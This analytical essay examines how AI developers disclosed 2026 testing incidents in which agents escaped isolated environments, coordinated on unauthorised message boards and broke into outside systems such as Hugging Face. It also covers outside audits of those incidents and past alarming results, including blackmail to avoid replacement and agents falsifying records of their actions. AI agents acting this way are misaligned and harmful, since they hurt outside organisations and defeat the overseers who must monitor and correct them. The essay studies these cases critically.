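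Anthropic also had something to gain. In the September report, it twice cites the difficulty of assessing and aligning its models as a reason to support "pacing" frontier AI development, which means slowing the most advanced work so that safety research can keep up. This argument is not in the July report. Anthropic made the argument on August 31, in the post where it first conceded that there were alignment problems. It also noted there that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing.

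The incidents may have strengthened Anthropic's support for pacing, or that support may have made it readier to accept a harsher reading of them. The timing fits both explanations. There are some signs that Anthropic was not simply inflating the threat. It wrote that the models had never tried to conceal their actions or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, that the failures were not of a new kind, and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. A company that wanted the most frightening account would presumably have left some of this out. But Anthropic also reported that its newer models did better, which is a useful comparison for a company that sells them. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

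Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so readers who distrust the company's motives can still examine part of its evidence. Its claims about the other incidents are harder to check, as are its experiments on the internal research model, which outsiders cannot run.

### METR's independent investigation

Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, and by September 9 the two had signed an agreement. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension. If work began around September 9, that term ended in early November.

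METR appears not to have published any conclusions from this investigation by December 5, 2026. It did publish other work on Anthropic in the meantime, which readers could easily mistake for the missing report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a document that Anthropic had written in August, and relied only on that document. In November, METR (2026) released a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research.

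Both publications show how much control a developer can have over an outside evaluator. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing, that METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and that their conclusions stayed the same. They expected future work to have different terms. For the Mythos 5.2 summary, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

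METR has not published a report, but the parties may have extended the investigation or METR may still be writing, so the absence of a report does not mean that it found something damaging. For now, Anthropic is the only source for the conclusion that the models were misaligned and for the assurance that no comparable incidents remain undiscovered. METR's involvement has still helped in one way, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

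### Why the companies behaved differently

Peer pressure clearly contributed to Anthropic's search, since the company says so and started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It does not explain why Anthropic published what it found. Anthropic's report probably put pressure on other companies, because it named Irregular, which gave journalists a firm to ask about. OpenAI followed five days later. Google was under the most pressure, because its three competitors had all admitted to incidents by mid-August. On September 16, OpenAI announced six more and a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Yet Google confirmed its own case only two days later, after the press had the story.

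Fear of a leak is harder to rule out. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so at first it could probably have kept the matter quiet. Once it told them, either could have disclosed it, and Anthropic published three days later. One of the incidents had also left public traces. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes how an outsider using the name Boyd identified the malicious package that Anthropic's model had uploaded. Boyd seems to have written this up in early August, after Anthropic's report, though the company had not named the package. Fear of a leak would have been reasonable, since both Meta's and Google's cases reached journalists within weeks.

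An honest company and one that expected a leak would both have published around July 30. Evidence that a journalist had approached Anthropic beforehand would favour the leak explanation, but none has emerged. The fourth incident is a little more informative, because nobody outside Anthropic appears to have been asking about a January test of an early version of an older model. Anthropic had reason to expect discovery by September, since METR would have seen the transcripts, but only because it had invited METR in. A company mainly concerned with containing the story would have had little reason to do that.

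The companies do not appear to have been seeking publicity, at least not the kind that advertises a product by showing how dangerous it is. Anthropic stressed that its models had used basic techniques and had found no complex vulnerabilities, which would do little to promote them as hacking tools. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that such incidents had eroded trust in the leading models, and that security now mattered more to companies choosing a supplier. Meta had just launched a coding tool for such customers, and its statement was vague, as one would expect if it thought the news would hurt sales.

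A company may still want publicity for its honesty. In July, Anthropic listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, starting with having found them through a "proactive review". The dates don't show whether Anthropic sincerely wanted to inform people or wanted to be known for informing them. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to believe the report, because a reputation for honesty is only worth having if the company's statements prove true when others check them.

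All the companies had an interest in placing the fault with Irregular, because a wrongly connected test environment embarrasses the supplier, while a model that attacks strangers may discourage customers from using it. The wording of news reports therefore mattered to them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their environment. Constantin argues that one problem at one vendor largely explains what looked like four companies losing control of four models.

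That argument explains how the models got onto the internet but not what they did there. All the cases involved an open connection, yet some models stopped when they saw that a target was real and others continued. Irregular has an interest here too, because the companies it would have to contradict are its clients. It told The Record that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", which Martin points out is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which suggests that they shared the blame.

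Anthropic did use the vendor explanation in July, citing a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. But it said in the same report that both companies should have checked the connection and monitored the tests, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. By September it had moved much of the blame onto its own models, which a company trying to shift responsibility would have avoided. Google's statement mentions only changes that its partner had made. Meta's is too short to support a conclusion.

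The companies may also have had different habits. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company and had already described bad behaviour by its models in system cards, so publishing another account was a smaller step than it would have been for a company without that practice. Four companies are too few to separate habit from motive, and their circumstances were not randomly assigned.

The fault may also have affected companies other than these four. Irregular refers to "relevant labs" without listing them, and two of the four cases became public only because someone talked to the press. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating incidents on that scale. Many may be trivial or false alarms, but the few break-ins the companies have described publicly are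 a small and possibly unrepresentative part of what they are investigating.

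## OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The break-in that led Anthropic to search its own records became public because the victim, Hugging Face, announced it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face reported that an automated attacker had entered its systems, but it did not know who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models had done it. During an internal cybersecurity test, many copies of two models, working as agents, had escaped an isolated environment, coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and used credentials they found online to enter Hugging Face's servers.

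OpenAI could not keep the event out of the news, whereas Google kept its own cases out for seven weeks. OpenAI could still decide how soon to admit its part, how much to say about the warnings its staff had received before the attack, and how much to let outsiders check its account.

### What OpenAI knew at each date

Almost everything public about OpenAI's side of the timeline comes from a technical report that OpenAI released on August 26. According to the report, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI found evidence of this only on July 20.

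| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unclear |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | Took the store offline, tightened access, and resumed tests on July 7 |
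| July 16–17 | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as its customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Agents in a test were behaving strangely inside OpenAI's network | Investigated and began shutting down the tests |
| July 20–21 | Agents had stored credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

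OpenAI probably didn't yet suspect its own models on July 17, though its inquiry that day could have been a way to find out how much Hugging Face knew. The tests kept running until July 19, by which time agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. If OpenAI had suspected them, it would have had good reason to stop them sooner, if only to protect itself. If so, the company didn't hide the attack for a week, but it failed to notice hundreds of its agents attacking another business. Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), treated this failure of monitoring as one of the report's main findings.

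The earlier signals are harder to classify, because some people at OpenAI had information that others lacked. On June 27, responders recognised that agents were using a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The information seems to have stopped somewhere between the on-call staff and those leaders. No public evidence shows whether someone suppressed it or neglected to pass it on.

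OpenAI reported part of its July 5 findings the next day, when it told JFrog, which makes the software for the internal store, about the flaw that the agents had exploited. Software companies have long-established customs for reporting flaws in one another's products, but no comparable custom led OpenAI to tell anyone that its models had attacked the network on which it was testing them. The staff may have seen only a software problem and handled it as one.

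In its August report, OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That wording is generous to the company, because responders knew by June 27 that agents were moving around the internal network by an unintended route. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had seized administrator control of the store, and it restarted its cyber tests two days later. It had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within days.

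### The pressure to own up

On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left with an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face would therefore probably have traced the attack to OpenAI soon, even if OpenAI had said nothing.

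In the terms of Bertomeu and colleagues' model, OpenAI's cost of disclosure had become negative, because if it had kept quiet, Hugging Face could have told a more damaging story. A candid company and a calculating one would both have gone public at about this time, so the July 21 admission is little evidence of which kind OpenAI is. OpenAI deserves some credit for its speed, because it could have said for weeks that it was still investigating. Speaking early also let it describe its own role before Hugging Face or a journalist did.

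The August report is better evidence of candour. In it, OpenAI disclosed the sighting in May, the advice of June 27 and the decision to restart the tests, none of which Hugging Face could have discovered by examining its own servers. OpenAI also disclosed that in late May, during unrelated work, agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. These are statements against interest, because they would help a plaintiff argue that the company had been warned. Some of this might have come out anyway, since OpenAI staff had already spoken in public about the events in May and outside researchers had spent days in the company's offices.

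OpenAI says it hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and that it retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. In the United States, having an investigator assist a company's lawyers can help the company argue that the investigator's work is legally privileged and doesn't have to be given to a plaintiff. Companies often hire investigators this way after a security breach, so the arrangement shows that OpenAI took the risk of a lawsuit seriously, but not that it had something particular to hide.

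### What OpenAI and Hugging Face released

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's report. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions by the attackers. Hugging Face also had an interest in presenting the AI attack as unprecedented, because customers may forgive a host more readily for losing to such an attack than for leaving ordinary weaknesses open. But it had first reported the break-in before it knew who the attacker was, and its reconstruction included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

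On August 5, OpenAI staff disclosed the message board in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. They said that such boards dated back to May and that agents had kept attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. They also showed some of the messages that agents had written to one another.

OpenAI's written report came three weeks later and ran to 37 pages, almost all prose. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and a hypothetical message in place of the real ones from the talk. The report also left out the prompt OpenAI's researchers had used to start the agents, and the company did not answer Forlini's question about it.

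OpenAI may have left out the code to keep methods from attackers, but that hardly explains why it left out messages its staff had already shown to a conference audience. The company or its lawyers may have wanted a calmer document, but there is no evidence either way. The prompt matters because it could show whether the researchers had invited the agents to break rules. Apparently they had not, since the instructions told each agent to use one specified method and warned that any other would count as a failure, according to the outside analysis that METR and Redwood Research published the same day.

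OpenAI's report is alarming about AI in general and reassuring about OpenAI's products. In it, OpenAI describes the models' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape" and urges organisations to use more AI for defence, which it sells. It also stresses that customers' data was unaffected, that a research prototype it never intended to release was mainly responsible, and that its commercial products have safeguards the test lacked. All of this may be true, but the combination is convenient for a company that wants customers to think its models are both powerful and safe. The claim about safeguards has some outside support. METR thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not test this.

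### What the outside researchers could examine

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a 91-page analysis. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and was a METR contractor for this project. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

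OpenAI set the period they could study as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records they received dated from July 7 or later, and Forlini gave the scope as July 7 to 13. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because agents first gained administrator control of the store that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates excluded the sightings in May and the whole period in which OpenAI found out what its agents had done.

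The agreed questions narrowed the analysis further. There were seven:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the seventh question. It was sensible, but a "yes" would also suit the company, because a badly designed test is less worrying than models that would behave this way anywhere. Wijk and colleagues found that the test contributed to the behavior.

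Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether the safeguards had worked, how far the damage went, or how well OpenAI had investigated. They therefore could not assess the June 27 decision not to stop the test, even though it fell within the dates they were permitted to study. Their analysis covers the models' conduct in great detail but hardly covers OpenAI's. They also did not check OpenAI's own report, which drew on their work but which they did not see before publication. No outside researcher has publicly confirmed OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when.

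METR had described a fuller kind of investigation in an earlier post, to establish whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR also favoured experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The agreement with OpenAI included none of this.

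The access was extensive within its scope. Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board, and about 1,300 transcripts that showed the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had made off-limits to its own researchers too.

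At first, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would miss agents that used the message board but did not match the searches. After Wijk and colleagues pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. To check their coverage, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their final set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

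Wijk and colleagues could not read that much text in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI paid no fee but provided about $400,000 worth of free use of the model.

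### Why METR called it a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI had let them in while its own inquiry was still running, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data when they pointed out what was missing. The other developers in the Irregular affair had allowed nothing comparable by the end of August, though Anthropic was in talks with METR.

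Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they had a motive for the praise. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want its report to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. This is a reason to be more cautious about the report's tone and emphasis than about its findings.

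OpenAI could remove anything from the published version that was not already public. It also limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version. In return, METR kept the right to describe the terms of the work and to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. METR stated that it had not. This safeguard is useful because, if OpenAI had insisted on hiding a major finding, readers would at least have known that one existed.

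Some unflattering material remained after the editing. The analysis reports that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. It also says that, according to several people at OpenAI, these models had shown a general tendency since at least May to set up unauthorised message boards.

That second point seems to conflict with OpenAI's report, which attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets may be impossible to attack in the required way. Impossible tasks were therefore common, and message boards seem to have been common too. OpenAI may have meant that the combination was rare, but it had been running such tests since at least June, when similar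 trouble occurred.

### More incidents and voluntary deadlines

In the August report, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training or testing. It went further on September 12, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. On September 16, when it disclosed the six further incidents, it also adopted voluntary deadlines for reporting such incidents.

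A deadline for reporting incidents can be more valuable than a single admission, because the company accepts it before knowing how bad the next incident will be. It also gives outsiders reason to be suspicious of a late report, although only OpenAI's own records would show when it discovered an incident. Breaking a voluntary promise carries no legal penalty by itself.

OpenAI may have published the six incidents together because an internal review had just finished. It may also have wanted to get the bad news over with at once, since six separate announcements would have kept it in the headlines for longer. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a firm can disclose in bursts like this even when it has no interest in being candid. A leak would also have been more damaging after the July attack, because journalists now knew what to ask about. These explanations predict much the same behaviour, so the timing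 does not help to choose between them.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The three published a letter on October 8, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals the next day.

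*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) quotes OpenAI as saying that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

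Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while this one was under way.

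Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

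OpenAI could be right that Korbak broke a rule in his dealings with METR, and he could still be right about the subject. The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the letter describes norms that changed after the fact. The written policies in force that summer and evidence of whether other staff had shared similar material without punishment would do much to settle the question, but neither side has published them.

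OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence, because employers often avoid discussing dismissals in detail for legal reasons. The researchers have a stake too, since they have reputations to defend and perhaps legal claims to bring, and they want the company to change its policies. Their letter's factual claims are somewhat more believable because it includes details that OpenAI could contradict and some that do not flatter the researchers, such as Wang's opening the message. But the three could not know first-hand why the company's leaders acted as they did.

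Retaliation for working with METR explains some of the three dismissals better than others. Only Korbak says that OpenAI named METR as the reason, and Wang was not part of the Hugging Face investigation. METR's analysis had been public for five weeks when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, so the dismissal could not have suppressed it, though it could have affected future work. The letter warns that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI told NPR that it has not abandoned its safety commitment.

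The letter is also some evidence against a serious cover-up of the July break-in. Its writers had a grievance and inside knowledge, but they did not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything about the attack. They called the investigation and the collaboration with outside auditors "among our proudest achievements". Two of them helped with that investigation and would want it to look good, but if they had known of a serious cover-up, the letter was an obvious place to mention it.

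They do say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Their evidence is second-hand, since they had already left the company, and nobody has measured the effect. But staff could become more cautious whatever OpenAI's motive was. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the whistleblower section of California's law does not cover disclosures to a private group like METR. Wijk and colleagues relied on nine researchers to explain the data and help them find what was missing. If staff answer the next evaluator more cautiously, the evaluator may not notice, and readers of the report would have no way to tell.

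## Alarming results published by AI companies, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described its models as powerful enough to change computer security, and its products as safe. Critics have long accused AI companies of going further and exaggerating how dangerous their models are in order to sell them. This threat inflation is the opposite of hiding bad news, the more common suspicion so far, and it leaves outsiders too frightened or frightened of the wrong thing.

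### The charge, premise by premise

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An alarming result signals that a model is capable.
2. Capability attracts customers, investors and favourable rules.
3. AI companies therefore overstate the alarm.

The first premise fits a result about hacking better than one about blackmail, which only shows a defect. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even talk of extinction works as advertising, because investors paying for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes an actual advertisement that uses the theme, an Anthropic commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI.

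The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Anthropic's value rose from about $60 billion in May 2025, when it published its blackmail result (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*), to around $380 billion by April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). But its products also improved a great deal, so the rise is weak evidence of what the warnings contributed. Some people in business think the warnings do harm. Fortune (2026) quotes an investor who blames Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the public's dislike of AI and for opposition to data centres. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, says airlines found that naming a fear about their own product was worse than saying nothing.

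Critics call the pursuit of favourable rules "regulatory capture", which here means persuading the state to adopt rules that a large company can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but that law exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties. A company trying to crush startups would presumably not have wanted that exemption.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a company with a real and alarming result would get the same benefits from publishing it. Only comparing the warning with the evidence can show that a company exaggerated.

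Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the charge. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He also points out that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He calls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, which weakens that example. Alexander's evidence is still good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that any particular result was accurate, and people who sincerely fear AI may be especially quick to believe an alarming result.

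### Who makes the charge

As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, said the resulting state laws were damaging startups. Gizmodo reports that he and his firm say they have sold much of their AI holdings, but that questions about his position have continued.

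When Yann LeCun said that such warnings served to shut out open models, he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta gave away the weights of many of its models, so rules against open models would have hurt it. LeCun now runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. But he has long doubted that AI will wipe out humanity, and he has continued to doubt it since leaving Meta.

Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, competes directly with Anthropic. In April 2026 he called Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and offering a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Five months later, Altman called for a slowdown because companies lacked adequate safeguards.

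Other critics have no AI product to protect. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay in a socialist magazine, argues that talk of human extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. Its author has a political stake, if not a financial one, in drawing readers' attention to that damage.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs of English. It released a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. Many news reports described the model as "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI itself called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

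OpenAI had tested how well the model predicted and continued text, and it published samples, noting how many attempts some had taken. It had not tested whether anyone could use the model to deceive people on a useful scale, so its warning about misuse was a forecast, not a report of an observed failure.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates announced that they had built their own copy of the full model, so withholding it had delayed outside access by about six months. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University, working with OpenAI, had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version less than a quarter of its size scored 6.07.

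OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 proved excessive. Spammers and propagandists started using language models later, when the models were much better, so OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of misuse but expected it too soon.

The commercial motive is hard to judge. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it set up a profit-making arm in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Amodei was then a senior researcher at OpenAI, and Alexander describes him as leading a faction that constantly argued its work was too dangerous to release, against colleagues more interested in raising money. Alexander sympathises with that faction. If his account is right, the caution came from the people least interested in using it to attract investors, though the company may have benefited anyway.

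### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. One test, as Goldman describes it, put the model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. It often threatened to expose the affair, and according to the system card it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement shared its values.

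Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model little choice but to accept replacement or resort to blackmail. The system card said that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% blackmail rate therefore applies only to this one scenario, a limit most headlines left out.

The card left out much that a critic would need, including the full prompts. A commenter in an online discussion with Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, complained that it had only "several lines" on a result that newspapers had reported widely. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic presumably hadn't expected the attention. The short description counts somewhat against the marketing theory, since a company planning a publicity campaign would probably have written more.

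Anthropic filled much of the gap in June 2025 with a study of 16 models from several developers, which Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite. In the main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its rivals' models shared the fault, but it published the code so that others could rerun the tests.

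In one version of the study, Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it thought it was being tested. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This suggests that the model wasn't just playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its beliefs is uncertain evidence, as Anthropic later conceded about the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic said it had seen no such blackmail in real use.

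The general warning has held up fairly well, because models in the 2026 testing accidents harmed real outsiders while pursuing a task. Those accidents give less support to the specific concern that a model would fight for its own survival, since Anthropic found no goals in them beyond the assigned tasks.

### The drone that attacked its operator

Unlike the blackmail test, the drone simulation that Colonel Tucker Hamilton described in May 2023 never took place. Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, though a human operator sometimes forbade a strike. He said the drone killed the operator for getting in its way and, when its trainers penalised that, destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

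The society published a summary, and news outlets around the world repeated the story as a test result. The Air Force then denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment". He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Hamilton had no obvious product to sell, and was warning his audience against relying too heavily on AI. The story spread because it came from an officer with a relevant job title and described a mechanism that researchers took seriously, in which a system rewarded for a narrow goal may remove whatever obstructs it. But the account didn't include the software used, the date or the number of runs. With any of those details, a journalist could have asked for the record of the test and learned that none existed.

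### AI-run espionage, November 2025

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people making a few of the decisions. This was a report of misuse by outsiders, not a designed test, and Anthropic based it on records of what the attackers had asked Claude to do.

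Security specialists complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been inside their systems. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a consultant who scored the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Bitdefender sells protection against hackers and could benefit from a frightening story, so Zugec's scepticism is a little more persuasive than Altman's.

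The report also named no victims and gave little basis for blaming China. Anthropic could have had good reasons for this, such as protecting the victims or an investigation, and the attackers had mostly used common hacking tools, which leave few distinctive traces. But these reasons don't help a reader judge whether the 80–90% figure is right. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic openly corrected a claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second, so the original wording greatly exaggerated the attack's speed.

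Some of the report was bad advertising for Claude. Anthropic wrote that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also admitted that spies had used Claude for weeks.

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises security managers, defends AI companies' reports of attackers misusing their models, while calling them marketing. Companies publish them to show customers that they caught and stopped the attacker. But only the company running the model can see this kind of misuse, so a reader who dismisses its reports has no better source.

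After Anthropic's report, US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. The Decoder reports that LeCun called the studies behind such warnings questionable. The objection to the missing evidence was sound, but to show regulatory capture, LeCun also needed some sign that Anthropic had written the report with a law in mind.

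### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the general public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom would use the model to search for flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. It also reports that Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. Unlike the seller in Altman's analogy, who charged $100 million for a shelter, Anthropic was paying, at least at first, though participants may become paying customers once the credits run out.

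Anthropic had asked the model to find flaws in real software, and reported that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By then, human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The figure of "thousands" was therefore partly extrapolated from this much smaller sample.

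Fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fixed, so Anthropic couldn't describe most of them without helping attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone can use it later to confirm that the document existed and has not changed. The hashes support Anthropic's claims only if someone eventually checks them against the documents.

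Anthropic was far less alarming about whether the model would misbehave. Its risk report, from which it had removed some passages for security or commercial reasons, called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights two more claims, that the model was Anthropic's best aligned so far and that it posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it fails. But the combination was also convenient for Anthropic, because the danger it stressed was the one with commercial value.

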